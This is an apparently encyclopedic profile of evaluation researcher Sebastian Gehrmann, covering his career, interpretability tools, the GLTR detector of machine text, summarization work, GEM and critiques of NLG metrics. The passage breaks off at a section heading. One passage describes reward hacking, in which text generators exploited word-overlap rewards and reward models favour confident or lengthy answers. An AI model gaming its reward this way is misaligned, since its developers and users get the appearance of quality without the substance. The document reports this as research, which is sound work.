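# Sebastian Gehrmann: career, main works and public views on evaluating language models

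## Education, posts and present role

Sebastian Gehrmann is a computer scientist who studies computer-generated text, especially how to evaluate it. He took his doctorate at Harvard and then spent about two years at Google designing evaluations. Since 2022 he has worked at Bloomberg, the New York company that sells financial data, software and news, where he is Head of Responsible AI. His research bears on AI safety because claims that a system is safe usually rest on tests, and in much of his published work he examines whether the usual tests measure what people think they measure. This also matters in practice at Bloomberg, because brokers, investment banks and hedge funds work under strict rules, and a company that builds AI products for them needs to find out beforehand how a product will respond to a request for help with insider trading.

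### Basic terms

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. It can write by adding each predicted word to the text and predicting again, and today's chatbots run on such models. Natural language generation (NLG) is the wider field of producing text by computer, including summaries, translations and answers to questions. In his dissertation, *Human-AI Collaboration for Natural Language Generation with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2020), Gehrmann explains that a system must plan what the text will contain and in what order, then put that plan into fluent, correct language. Older systems had separate components for these steps. Deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models, learns the whole path from input to finished text at once. This greatly improved the results but left no separate plan for a person to check. Interpretability researchers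 study what happens inside a model when it produces an output, partly to recover some of that lost visibility.

An evaluation metric is an automatic procedure for scoring the quality of generated text. A very simple one counts how many words in a machine's summary also occur in a human-written summary. It takes very little computation, but it gives "the fund sued the bank" and "the bank sued the fund" the same score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules on which developers compare their systems. Most benchmarks for generated text use metrics to score it, so a fault in the metric also affects the ranking.

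### Hamburg and Harvard

Gehrmann's CV of September 2024 lists a 2015 bachelor's degree in business informatics from Nordakademie, a German university of applied sciences. From 2011 he was a dual student, dividing his time between the university and Eppendorf AG, a laboratory-equipment maker in Hamburg. At Eppendorf he worked on customer relationship management tools and led training sessions for field engineers in several European countries. He also taught an introductory finance course at Nordakademie in 2013 and 2014.

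At Harvard he earned a master's degree in 2018 while working toward his doctorate. His advisers were Barbara Grosz and Alexander (Sasha) Rush. In his acknowledgments Gehrmann credits Grosz with introducing him to AI, and Rush with most of what he knows about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. His dissertation shows Grosz's influence. She had written in 1996 that AI should aim to build problem-solving partners for people, and Gehrmann applied that aim to writing by proposing that researchers design text-generating models as team members instead of autonomous agents.

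For this, a model must be interpretable, so that its users can follow how it arrived at a text, and controllable, so that they can change a step they disagree with and get a different text. The dissertation's example is a journalist who wants an abstract of her own long article. An ordinary summarization program gives her a finished paragraph, and if it picked the wrong passages, she can only discard the paragraph or rewrite it. The program Gehrmann has in mind also shows her which passages it treated as most relevant. She marks the ones she would have chosen, and it writes a new abstract.

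Gehrmann argues that journalists need a way to oversee the summaries, even if most are good, because they remain responsible for the text. Deep learning models pick up biases from their training data and make mistakes that nobody can readily explain. An explanation alone would not be enough, since a journalist who understands why the program chose the wrong passage still has the wrong summary. The closing chapter discusses how to evaluate text-generating models, which became his main subject after Harvard.

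His CV dates his doctorate to 2019. The title page of his dissertation is dated May 2020, but the next page has a 2019 copyright line. Most likely, he finished the work in 2019 and the title page shows the date on which Harvard awarded the degree.

### Internships and early collaborators

While at Harvard, he also spent time at three other organizations. In the summer of 2016 he was at the Bruno Kessler Foundation, a research institute in Trento, Italy, where he created an automatic mediator that guides people through making a visual story together. He spent the summers of 2018 and 2019 at Adobe in San Jose, studying how generated summaries help people understand long documents and share what is in them, which led to papers and patents. In the autumn of 2018 he was at IBM in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he worked on tools for steering how computers generate protein sequences, a project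 that produced candidate antibiotics. Across these different subjects, he repeatedly worked on systems in which a program proposes something and a person directs it.

Rush was Gehrmann's most frequent co-author in these years and co-wrote three of the six publications that Gehrmann selected for his CV. Hendrik Strobelt is joint first author of two of the three: GLTR, a tool that helps readers spot machine-written text, and a visual debugger for translation and related models. IBM Research's *Hendrik Strobelt* lists him as a senior research scientist who works on visualization, including the visualization of machine learning models. In his dissertation's acknowledgments, Gehrmann calls Strobelt instrumental in most of the work it presents and says that the two came from different backgrounds and had to learn each other's language. Hanspeter Pfister, of Harvard's visual computing group, also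 co-authored the debugger. Much of Gehrmann's early work took the form of interactive visual software, which is unsurprising given that two of his regular collaborators were visualization researchers.

Gehrmann has also worked with Yonatan Belinkov. They shared first authorship with Jesse Vig on a 2020 study of gender bias inside language models. That year they also taught a tutorial on interpretability with Ellie Pavlick at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics.

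### Google, 2020 to 2022

Gehrmann joined Google in New York in 2020 as a Senior Research Scientist. According to his CV, his job was to develop evaluation strategies for models that generate text, across many languages and tasks. An evaluation strategy is a plan for which tasks and languages to test, and whether to rely on a metric or paid readers to judge the output. As part of the job, he led more than 100 researchers on GEM, a shared benchmark project. He also worked with the teams building large language models so that they would evaluate those models responsibly and consistently.

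He also hosted or advised interns. Several of those listed on his CV were first authors of papers they wrote with him, according to his entry in dblp, a public database of computer science publications. Alon Jacovi's paper was about how people understand explanations of AI behavior, and Jiao Sun's was about metrics that treat dialects fairly. Kelechi Ogueji studied how compression affects multilingual models, and Mirac Suzgun, whom Gehrmann already knew from Harvard, tested models on unusually hard reasoning tasks.

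dblp lists Gehrmann as the tenth of 67 authors on the paper about PaLM, a large language model from Google in 2022. He is also an author of the technical report on its successor, PaLM 2, which Google released in May 2023, after he had left the company. His name there is in an alphabetical part of a very long list, so its position doesn't indicate how much he did. Gehrmann says only that he contributed to the two models, in a sentence about evaluating them. This is enough to describe him as one of the people who tested PaLM and PaLM 2, but not as one of their principal designers.

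The third, BLOOM, was not a Google model, though short biographies of Gehrmann suggest it was. Constellation Research's *Sebastian Gehrmann* says that at Google he worked on the development of several large language models, "including BLOOM, PaLM and PaLM 2". *Sebastian Gehrmann* on the website of TWIML, a machine learning podcast, has the same sentence, so the two are presumably copies of one text and count as a single piece of evidence. BLOOM came from BigScience, a one-year open collaboration that, by the count of BigScience (2022), involved more than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries and 250 institutions. Its aim was partly political. BigScience Workshop (2024), in *BLOOM*, objected that well-funded organizations develop most large language models and often keep them from the public, and offered a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it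 learns) that anyone could obtain.

Gehrmann's CV lists him as evaluation chair for BigScience. He was one of several people who chaired parts of the evaluation work, and his part was intrinsic evaluation, which examines a model's output directly rather than its usefulness for some further purpose. The original paper, *BLOOM* (2022), lists him as a contributor. He did this work while employed by Google, which probably explains why the model appears in his biographies. A later biography, AI Data & Analytics Network's *Sebastian Gehrmann*, written for a conference in November 2025, says only that he focused on model evaluation at Google.

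### Bloomberg since 2022

In 2022 Gehrmann moved to Bloomberg as Head of NLP in the office of the chief technology officer (CTO). His CV gives no month, but his entry in The Org, an online staff directory, lists November. He was responsible for the company's language technology strategy and worked with a team of more than 25 engineers and researchers to carry it out.

Most of the results went into the Bloomberg Terminal, the subscription software finance professionals use to look up prices, documents and news. One product turned questions in ordinary English into database queries. Another summarized earnings calls, in which a company's executives discuss their latest results with analysts. A third let users search the Terminal in natural language. The team also developed BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, and Gehrmann co-wrote the paper about it with eight others. This work differed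 from Google's because a research group can move on after publishing a benchmark score, but an analyst who gets a wrong figure from an earnings summary may trade on it.

In 2024 he became Technical Strategist for Responsible AI, still in the CTO's office, according to his CV of that September. His duties were to oversee the company's framework for responsible AI, shape its policies and practices, and act as an expert and teacher for colleagues and clients. AI Magazine's *Meet the Experts* (2024) still listed him as Head of NLP in its September issue, which the magazine's lead time would explain. By April 2025 Bloomberg was using his present title in a press release, reproduced in TeckNexus' *Bloomberg AI Researchers Mitigate Risks of “Unsafe” RAG LLMs and GenAI*. As of April 2026, his title on his GitHub profile was "head of Responsible AI at Bloomberg in the CTO office", and he described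 his work there as long-term strategy and research for the company's products. It is unclear whether the change from strategist to head brought new duties, since later biographies describe the job in almost the same words as the CV.

Gehrmann gave the fullest account of his day-to-day work in a 2025 podcast interview about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means giving a language model documents found by a search before it answers. In SuperDataScience's *Why RAG Makes LLMs Less Safe (and How to Fix It)*, he says his group wants to identify, block and monitor over time any attempts to use Bloomberg's AI improperly, whether deliberate or accidental. The group also does research. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the risks in that industry. All twelve authors work at Bloomberg, and two of them,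 David Rosenberg and Mark Dredze, had also been Gehrmann's co-authors on BloombergGPT.

He bases this on what he calls his mantra, that a system should be evaluated in the context in which people will use it. A language model's developer cannot foresee every use of it. Customers build it into products for hospitals, law firms and schools, in countries with different laws, so the developer's statement that the model is safe cannot cover all of them. Gehrmann thinks the organization that builds a product has to test it, because only that organization knows the product's data, its users and the rules that bind them. This reasoning is persuasive for finance, where advice to buy a particular share may break a rule even though the same sentence would be fine in a casual chat. Model developers still have some responsibility, and he accepts that they could train later models to resist a weakness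 once somebody has found it.

Testing is also only part of the job. In *Mitigating AI Content Risks in Finance*, his slides for a conference at Columbia University, Gehrmann (2025) asks what should happen after a filter catches a forbidden request, who reviews the case, and how the filter improves as a result. Earlier that year, when the podcast's host asked him to recommend a book, he chose *The Unaccountability Machine*, about organizations in which a customer with a problem can find nobody able to solve it. He said that the same applies to AI, and that a person who really needs an answer to a question the system blocks must have somewhere to take it.

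## Harvard and IBM: visual tools and controlled experiments

Gehrmann's dissertation argues that "human-machine collaboration is necessary to effectively generate natural language." Its first case study focuses on making a model interpretable, but not yet controllable. The model used medical records to identify patients with particular conditions, and clinicians rated the explanations of its decisions about as highly as those for simpler models, or higher. But the explanations were fixed, so clinicians couldn't test what would happen if something in the record were different. The next two case studies are interactive tools.

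### LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis

In 2016 many language models were recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time. After each word, the network updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which stores what it has retained so far. These numbers have no labels, and *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) helps users work out what they represent. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool picks out the numbers that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches a large collection of text for other passages where the same numbers are high. If the matches have something in common, the user has a hypothesis about what those numbers represent.

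The team first tried this on an artificial language of nested brackets, where they knew what the network had to track. When they selected the start of a fourth-level bracket, the tool returned other fourth-level passages. In a language model trained on newspaper text, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, although nobody had taught the model grammar. A list of matches can mislead, so they also computed the same patterns for all the noun and verb phrases in a labeled part of the data, and the patterns for the two kinds of phrase separated. Strobelt and colleagues say the tool gives clues but cannot confirm a hypothesis by itself. They also found that a single number rarely had a clear meaning in ordinary text, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas.

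About 5,600 people visited the tool's website in the first week, but only about a tenth of users tried the demo. Better evidence of the tool's usefulness came from a genomics researcher who adopted it and noticed that one layer of his network was using very few of its available states.

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Seq-Vis*, moved from what a model has learned to why it got a particular sentence wrong. They divided machine translation into five stages:

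1. The encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its context.
2. The decoder does the same for the translation produced so far.
3. Attention links the two, giving more weight to the source words that matter for the next word.
4. The model predicts a probability for every possible next word.
5. A search keeps several partial translations going and finally picks the best complete one.

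In their worked example, a German sentence should have become "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets." The model instead produced "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", losing *dunkel* (dark). The user checks each stage in turn. The encoder's numbers for *dunkel* resemble those for the same word in the training data, so the encoder seems fine. The decoder's state resembles states that led to "dark" or "darkness", and attention is strongly focused on *dunkel*. At the prediction stage, "to" is only slightly ahead of "dark", but the search kept so few alternatives that it never explored "dark". The user then makes a "what if" edit by clicking on "dark" to force that choice, and the model completes the sentence correctly.

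The team concluded that the search was the most likely cause of the error. This is partly a judgment, since a model that had ranked "dark" first would not have needed a wider search. But the edit showed that the model could finish the sentence properly once it had the right word, which looking at the numbers alone could not have shown. Gehrmann and Strobelt later worked together on exBERT, which displays the attention and internal representations of transformers (the design behind today's language models), and LMdiff, which compares two models' predictions for the same text word by word.

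### GLTR: coloring words by how predictable they are

These tools were for people who build or train models, whereas GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room) was for anyone who wanted to know whether a machine had written a text. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) starts from how programs choose words. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tens of thousands of those words are very unlikely, but their combined probability is high enough that a program drawing from the whole vocabulary will regularly pick an odd one, and the text soon stops making sense. Developers therefore favor the most likely words. Some allow only the top 40 at each step. Others lower a setting called temperature, which exaggerates the differences in probability. At a temperature of 0.7, a word that was a tenth as likely as the most likely word becomes about one twenty-seventh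 as likely. The output reads better, but it contains fewer surprising words than human writing, because people often use such words to say something particular.

GLTR checks for this shortage. For each word in a text, a language model ranks every possible word given the words before it, and GLTR colors the actual word by its rank. Green means the top 10, yellow the top 100, red the top 1,000 and violet anything lower. The example below uses invented ranks for the sentence "The baker opened her shop at gunpoint." It leaves out the first word because nothing comes before it.

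| Word | Invented rank | Color |
|---|---|---|
| baker | 700 | red |
| opened | 25 | yellow |
| her | 4 | green |
| shop | 2 | green |
| at | 5 | green |
| gunpoint | 3,000 | violet |

A program that used this same model and chose only from the top 40 words could not have written "baker" or "gunpoint", but it might have ended the sentence with "dawn". One sentence proves little, so a reader should look at the mix of colors across a whole passage. GLTR also shows the probability of each word and the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when the model gives one word nearly all the probability and high when it spreads the probability across many words.

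Gehrmann and colleagues tested the measures on 50 texts from each of six sources. The machine-written texts came from two settings of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and from Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s system for reporting local sports and elections. The human texts came from children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts. A simple classifier using only the four color bands had an AUC of 0.87, meaning an 87% chance of rating a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. A classifier based on which words occurred scored 0.63, and guessing would score 0.5. The human texts used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machine-written ones.

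They also ran a study with 35 student volunteers from a university course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colors, had a short tutorial, and then judged five more with them, with a limit of 90 seconds. The tutorial was their only training. Each round had two texts by GPT-2, one by Heliograf and two from the *New York Times*, and the researchers randomly assigned the texts to rounds. Accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colors to 72.3% with them.

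The first figure is worse than it looks, because three of every five texts were machine-written and a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. Some of the improvement could come from practice or from the tutorial, since every student did the round without colors first and no comparison group did two rounds without them. The participants were also studying the subject, and they saw text from only two systems. The study does not show how well the general public would do, whether the students became better at spotting such text without the tool, or whether the colors would help against someone trying to avoid detection. Gehrmann and his co-authors expected that forcing a program to use unlikely words to evade detection would make its text less coherent and so easier for people to spot.

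### Do these statistics still work?

*A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) calls GLTR a "major milestone", and researchers still use its basic idea as a baseline. For example, *DetectRL-X* (2026), a test of detectors in several languages, includes Log-Rank, which averages the ranks of all the words in a text.

Rank is a weak signal on newer models, though. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) rebuilt GLTR as an automatic classifier that used a larger version of GPT-2 to rank words. It scored 0.73 on text from 30 models, on the same scale as before. It scored 0.62 on unfamiliar kinds of text, where the machine-written examples came from GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. A neural network trained on labeled examples scored 0.99 and 0.89 on the same two tests.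 Most of the 30 models were old, so even the 0.73 is little evidence of how well the classifier works on current ones. Some of the decline may be due to the ranking model, since a word that GPT-2 ranks low may rank high in a recent model.

El Attar and colleagues found that three simple, readable measures of vocabulary, such as the share of distinct words in a text, did much better than GLTR on the unfamiliar material. Rank works far better for some generators than others. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), with false alarms held to 1%, Log-Rank caught about 96% of texts by the Chinese model ChatGLM but only 19% of those by an older version of Claude. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) reports that Log-Rank also does much worse after small changes to the text.

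Detection by other methods has become very accurate. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading chatbots whether a person or a machine had written each of more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones, as did Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector. Among 9,687 human texts, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the finding that general chatbots now match its product does little to promote the company. The chatbots also explain their verdicts in ordinary language and quote the passages they relied on, which serves GLTR's purpose of giving non-experts a reason as well as a score. They are less accurate when a person supplied the ideas and a machine wrote or polished the wording. On a smaller sample of such texts, the best model judged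 the wording correctly 81% of the time.

Most people are still poor at recognizing AI-generated text without help. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites experiments in which 4,600 participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, and other work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. But in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), by Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 254 Czech speakers who were shown pairs of texts learned to tell the difference when they were told immediately whether they had picked the human one. Experience with chatbots may matter even more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority vote of five frequent users caught every article in the hardest condition, where a model had written the text and then disguised it. Two statistical detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, caught 7% and 23%. The users' most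 common clue was words that chatbots overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial". These users had learned from experience which words to look for, whereas GLTR drew readers' attention to words that were too predictable.

### Choosing what to say before saying it

GLTR let people inspect a finished text. Gehrmann's work on summarization added a step to the writing process that they could control. Summarization systems at the time could copy words from an article or generate their own, and they copied far too much. *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (Gehrmann, Deng and Rush, 2018) started from a system in which more than half of the copied words were in runs of over ten words, compared with a tenth in summaries written by people.

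To fix this, they split the job in two. First, a separate program, the content selector, gives every word in the article a probability of belonging in the summary. It is trained on existing articles and their summaries to predict which words appear in both. Then the summarizer writes as before, but it can copy only words whose probability is above a threshold. It can still produce a blocked word from its own vocabulary. One test article described Angela Merkel on holiday with "her husband, chemistry professor joachim sauer". The original system copied the whole phrase. With his name and profession blocked, the new one wrote only "her husband".

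On a standard collection of news articles, the score on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, rose from 36.4 to 38.3, a modest gain on a type of metric that Gehrmann later criticized. The selector also needed very little data. When the team applied a summarizer trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles to the *New York Times*, a selector trained on only 1,000 sentences from the *Times* raised the score by almost five points. Three attempts to build the selection into the training of a single model did not match the two-step version. However, the summaries became less original, with only 0.5% of their words not found in the article, compared with 14.8% in the human-written summaries.

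With this selection step, the dissertation presents a working version of the program Gehrmann imagines for the journalist, an approach he calls collaborative semantic inference. The program also works in reverse, so the user can write a summary and see which parts of the document it covers. This shows that such collaboration is possible, but it does not establish the thesis's claim that collaboration is necessary. The improvement in ROUGE does not support that claim either, because the program achieved it without user guidance.

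### Tracing gender bias through a model

LSTMVis could suggest that part of a network tracked certain information, but it could not show that the network used it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), a study of gender bias, addressed this problem with a method from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their illness. To understand the drug, a researcher has to separate its direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, the drug corresponds to a change to the input, and the aspirin to a component inside the model.

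Their example begins "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. A model with no preference would have a ratio of 1. After the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio was 13.1. They define the total effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, which here is about 92.6. Two further measurements show how much of this passes through a given component:

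- **Indirect effect:** keep "nurse" in the sentence, but set the component to the value it would have had with "man". Any change in the ratio must have come through that component.
- **Direct effect:** change "nurse" to "man", but hold the component at its "nurse" value. Any change must have come by another route.

Researchers can run the same sentence through a model as often as they like, changing one thing each time. They can't do this with a patient, because nobody can observe how someone who took a drug would have done without it.

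The main finding was that a small part of the model produced most of the effect. The team tested attention heads, the components that determine how much weight each word gives to the others, on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the most likely ending depends on whether the model links "she" to the nurse or the farmer. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads selected were all in two neighboring layers. In a separate test using 169 professions, changing 4% of the neurons, the individual numbers inside the model, was enough to match the full effect.

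These components do not all act independently. In the same small model, the effects of changing each neuron separately added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore miss most of their combined effect. For the heads, by contrast, the separate effects added up to nearly the combined effect.

Larger versions of GPT-2 generally showed more bias. On the sentences about pairs of people, the total effect rose from 0.25 in the small version to 1.05 in the largest. An untrained copy of the small model scored 0.07, so the bias came mostly from training. Two other models that predict text from left to right gave similar results for attention heads, but results were mixed for models such as BERT, which fill in missing words. The sentences were short and formulaic, and most tests treated gender as either male or female. The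 researchers found where the effect was concentrated but did not try to remove it. Their study is still the strongest evidence from this part of Gehrmann's career about a model's internal workings, because they changed the components they were making claims about.

### Designing antibiotics at IBM

Gehrmann's protein project at IBM was a search for antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill bacteria. Payel Das, Tom Sercu and colleagues, including Gehrmann and Strobelt, published the results in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2021. Their model learned to represent known peptides as points in a mathematical space and to turn new points back into sequences. Classifiers guided the search toward regions likely to contain peptides with the desired properties, and further classifiers and molecular simulations then narrowed the candidates.

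The team made and tested 20 of the peptides in the laboratory within 48 days. Two were highly potent against a range of bacteria, including a strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* that resists several drugs. *E. coli* showed little tendency to develop resistance to them, and both had low toxicity in cell tests and in mice. The team did not test them in people.

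## Evaluating generated text: surveys, shared benchmarks and reward models

The problem Gehrmann has worked on longest is that a text can be right in many ways. An article has thousands of acceptable summaries, but most metrics compare a system's summary with just one of them, a human-written reference. Suppose the reference is "The airline will resume flights to Cairo on Monday." One system produces "The airline will suspend flights to Cairo on Monday." Another produces "After the weekend, the carrier is flying to Egypt's capital again." The first summary is false, but a metric that counts shared words scores it much higher because it contains eight of the reference's nine words. The second is true but contains only two of them, "the" and "to".

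### Faults in the usual tests

While at Google, Gehrmann and his colleagues Clark and Sellam reviewed some 20 years of research on this and related problems. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022, published in a journal in 2023) found serious faults in the metrics, the human ratings that researchers use to check them, and the datasets.

ROUGE, the most common metric for summaries, counts shared words and phrases. Every paper that introduced a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used it, and 69% used no other metric. Several studies in the review found that ROUGE scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of a summary's content or language. A system can raise its score by writing longer summaries, up to a certain length. Newer metrics use neural networks to compare meanings, but they can still give a high score to a false sentence with similar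 wording.

Gehrmann and colleagues also doubt that any single number could describe a text's quality. In one set of summaries, people's scores for good language had almost no correlation with their scores for covering the source. Even accuracy has several parts. Changing a "former London mayoral candidate" into a "former London mayor" misreports the article, whereas adding a true fact from elsewhere may be harmless or even useful. They therefore want narrower metrics that each measure one clearly defined quality.

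Researchers can instead ask people to rate the texts, but they often do this badly. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 165 papers and found that "fluency" had 15 different meanings and that more than half of the rating questions did not define the quality being rated. A typical study covers about 100 texts, but researchers would need about 10,000 perfect judgments to detect a one-point difference between two translation systems on a 100-point scale. Careful rating is also expensive. One method for finding factual errors took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 per 300-word text.

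The datasets also have faults. In the CNN/*Daily Mail* collection, the reference summaries are bullet points that the news sites wrote for their homepages, and readers preferred the first three sentences of the article to these summaries. In XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, more than 70% of the references contain information missing from the article. A system trained on them learns to invent details, and a metric that compares its output with similar references may score it higher for doing so. Gehrmann and colleagues recommended that researchers stop using CNN/*Daily Mail* for summarization. The criticism also applies to Gehrmann's own 2018 summarizer, which relied on that collection and on ROUGE.

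They then checked 66 papers from three 2021 conferences against their recommendations. The average paper followed 27.3% of them, and the best followed 58.1%. The table shows some of the results. The totals differ because not every recommendation applied to every paper.

| Practice | Papers that followed it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test on more than one dataset | 47 of 56 | 84% |
| Have people rate the output | 48 of 66 | 73% |
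| Discuss the method's limitations | 19 of 65 | 29% |
| Test whether differences in the ratings could be chance | 12 of 48 | 25% |
| Release the system's output on the test set | 2 of 65 | 3% |
| Release the human ratings | 1 of 48 | 2% |
| Calculate how many ratings the study needs | 0 of 48 | 0% |

These figures overstate how well the papers did, because a paper got credit for doing something even if it did it poorly. But the three researchers wrote the list themselves and did not expect any one paper to follow all of it. The clearest result is that researchers often collected ratings but almost never shared them. This keeps metrics from improving, because metric designers need other people's outputs and ratings to test their metrics on.

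Gehrmann and colleagues mainly recommend that researchers stop treating evaluation as a contest. A ranking can identify the best of ten summarizers without showing whether that summarizer is good enough to use. They want developers to publish an evaluation report that combines several metrics with well-documented human ratings and lists the conditions under which the model fails. For example, they compared the scores of 33 summarization models on ordinary news and on articles about COVID-19, which was missing from the original data, and the models consistently did worse on the COVID-19 articles. Developers could use the report to tell users how large a drop to expect. Gehrmann and colleagues also ask researchers to correct or retire faulty datasets, and paper reviewers to insist on better evaluation.

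They argue that shared software would keep the extra work small. That is plausible for running several metrics or publishing a model's output, but software won't much reduce the cost of expert ratings at $30 a text.

### GEM and SEAHORSE

Gehrmann had started building such software with a large group of collaborators a year before the survey. *GEM*, short for Generation, Evaluation and Metrics, began with 13 datasets in 18 languages. According to *The GEM Benchmark* (2021), it was meant to let researchers test systems consistently and try out new evaluation methods. The organizers called it a "living" benchmark because they planned to keep adding datasets and metrics. An ordinary benchmark tends to keep the tests and metrics it was released with, because new systems must be evaluated the same way as old ones for a fair comparison.

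The first version of GEM was hard to extend. The organizers managed all the data centrally, and the metrics ran in a single program, where they could conflict with each other and required more computing power than some participants had. *GEMv2* (Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) gave each dataset its own online repository and let developers load any dataset with the same few lines of code. This version had 40 datasets in 51 languages. Each dataset came with a data card, which explains who made the dataset and how, its risks, and how to evaluate systems on it.

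GEMv2 also dealt with the shortage of published outputs. A developer could submit a system's texts online, and GEM would calculate the scores and add the texts to a public collection. If someone later invented a better metric, they could apply it to the old texts without rebuilding the systems. Language coverage was uneven. English appeared in 28 of the 40 datasets, about two-thirds of the languages appeared in only one dataset, and most of the variety came from three large multilingual collections.

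There is little evidence that GEM became a common standard. *Dolphin* (2023), a benchmark for Arabic, describes both versions of GEM among earlier multilingual benchmarks. *SEAHORSE* (2023), a set of human ratings, took its articles from four GEM datasets, but Gehrmann, Clark and other Google researchers created it, so it is weak evidence of adoption elsewhere. Neither shows that outside developers regularly submitted their systems' output, which GEMv2 needed for its public collection to grow.

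*SEAHORSE* supplied the kind of ratings the survey had found missing. Trained, full-time raters answered up to six yes-or-no questions about each of 96,645 summaries in six languages. They judged whether a summary was understandable, free of repetition and grammatical, and then whether it was fully supported by the article, gave the main ideas and was concise. Additional raters answered the same questions for a subset of the summaries. Raters agreed 82% of the time overall, but only 73% of the time on whether the article supported the summary.

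The ratings support the survey's criticism of references. Raters found that the article fully supported only 54% of the human-written reference summaries, compared with 69% of those by a version of Google's PaLM trained for the task. This doesn't show that PaLM's summaries were better written, because some of the references were never meant to stand alone and could include facts from elsewhere. But a metric that treats the references as the ideal answer would penalize a system for keeping to its source.

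The researchers also trained a metric on the ratings to predict whether the article supported a summary. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. ROUGE-L, used here to compare each summary with its article, had a correlation of 0.13.

### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard is a fixed benchmark that became too easy for newer models. Mirac Suzgun led the project in 2022, and Gehrmann was the fourth author. The team selected 23 tasks from a collection of more than 200 language tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that these were tasks on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater. The benchmark was a standard test of general reasoning for several years. By early 2025, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), leading models scored above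 90% and developers had stopped reporting their results on it. Some tasks also had shortcuts. In one about recognizing shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three line commands. Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones, on which the best model then averaged 44.8%, but that score predates today's models. The original is still useful for studying benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used models' scores on its tasks to estimate the models' underlying abilities, and found that existing methods often measured little more than a model's size.

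### Reward models and metrics

Developers also use automatic scores to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model that has usually learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Unlike a metric, which researchers use to measure how good a system is, a reward model is used to change the system. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (October 2025), Gehrmann argued that researchers working on metrics and those working on reward models are both trying to predict what people will think of a text, but largely don't learn from each other.

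The two fields used to be closer. From about 2016, researchers used word-overlap metrics directly as rewards, and some systems learned to produce clumsy text full of high-scoring words. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the score instead of learning what its developers wanted. Metrics that compare meanings reduced the problem. One was BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings that Gehrmann had helped extend beyond English. Researchers tested it in a yearly competition for translation metrics in 2020 and tried it as a reward the next year.

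Meanwhile, other researchers had developed reward models based on human preferences, first for games and robots and later for text. Gehrmann notes that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, did not cite the earlier work on rewards for text or evaluate its own reward model. Researchers have since found that reward models may favor confident answers, good style over good content, or long answers, which ROUGE was already known to favor.

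#### The citation analysis

To measure the separation, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and examined about 10,000 of each field's citations per year. He sorted the cited papers by words in their titles and abstracts, using "metric" to identify research on metrics and "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" to identify research on reward models. He used "judge" for a third field, which studies language models as judges, meaning general models that developers prompt to grade a text.

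Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to another. In papers on reward models, almost 40% of citations went to other work on reward models. In papers on metrics, 15% to 20% went to other work on metrics, and there were too few papers on judges to draw conclusions. Keywords are a rough guide, since many papers mention a metric in the abstract without being about metrics. It is also unclear how often two neighboring fields ought to cite each other. But the pattern stayed the same for five years while research on reward models grew rapidly, so the separation is probably real. Gehrmann used two small experiments to examine whether it does any harm.

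#### Two experiments

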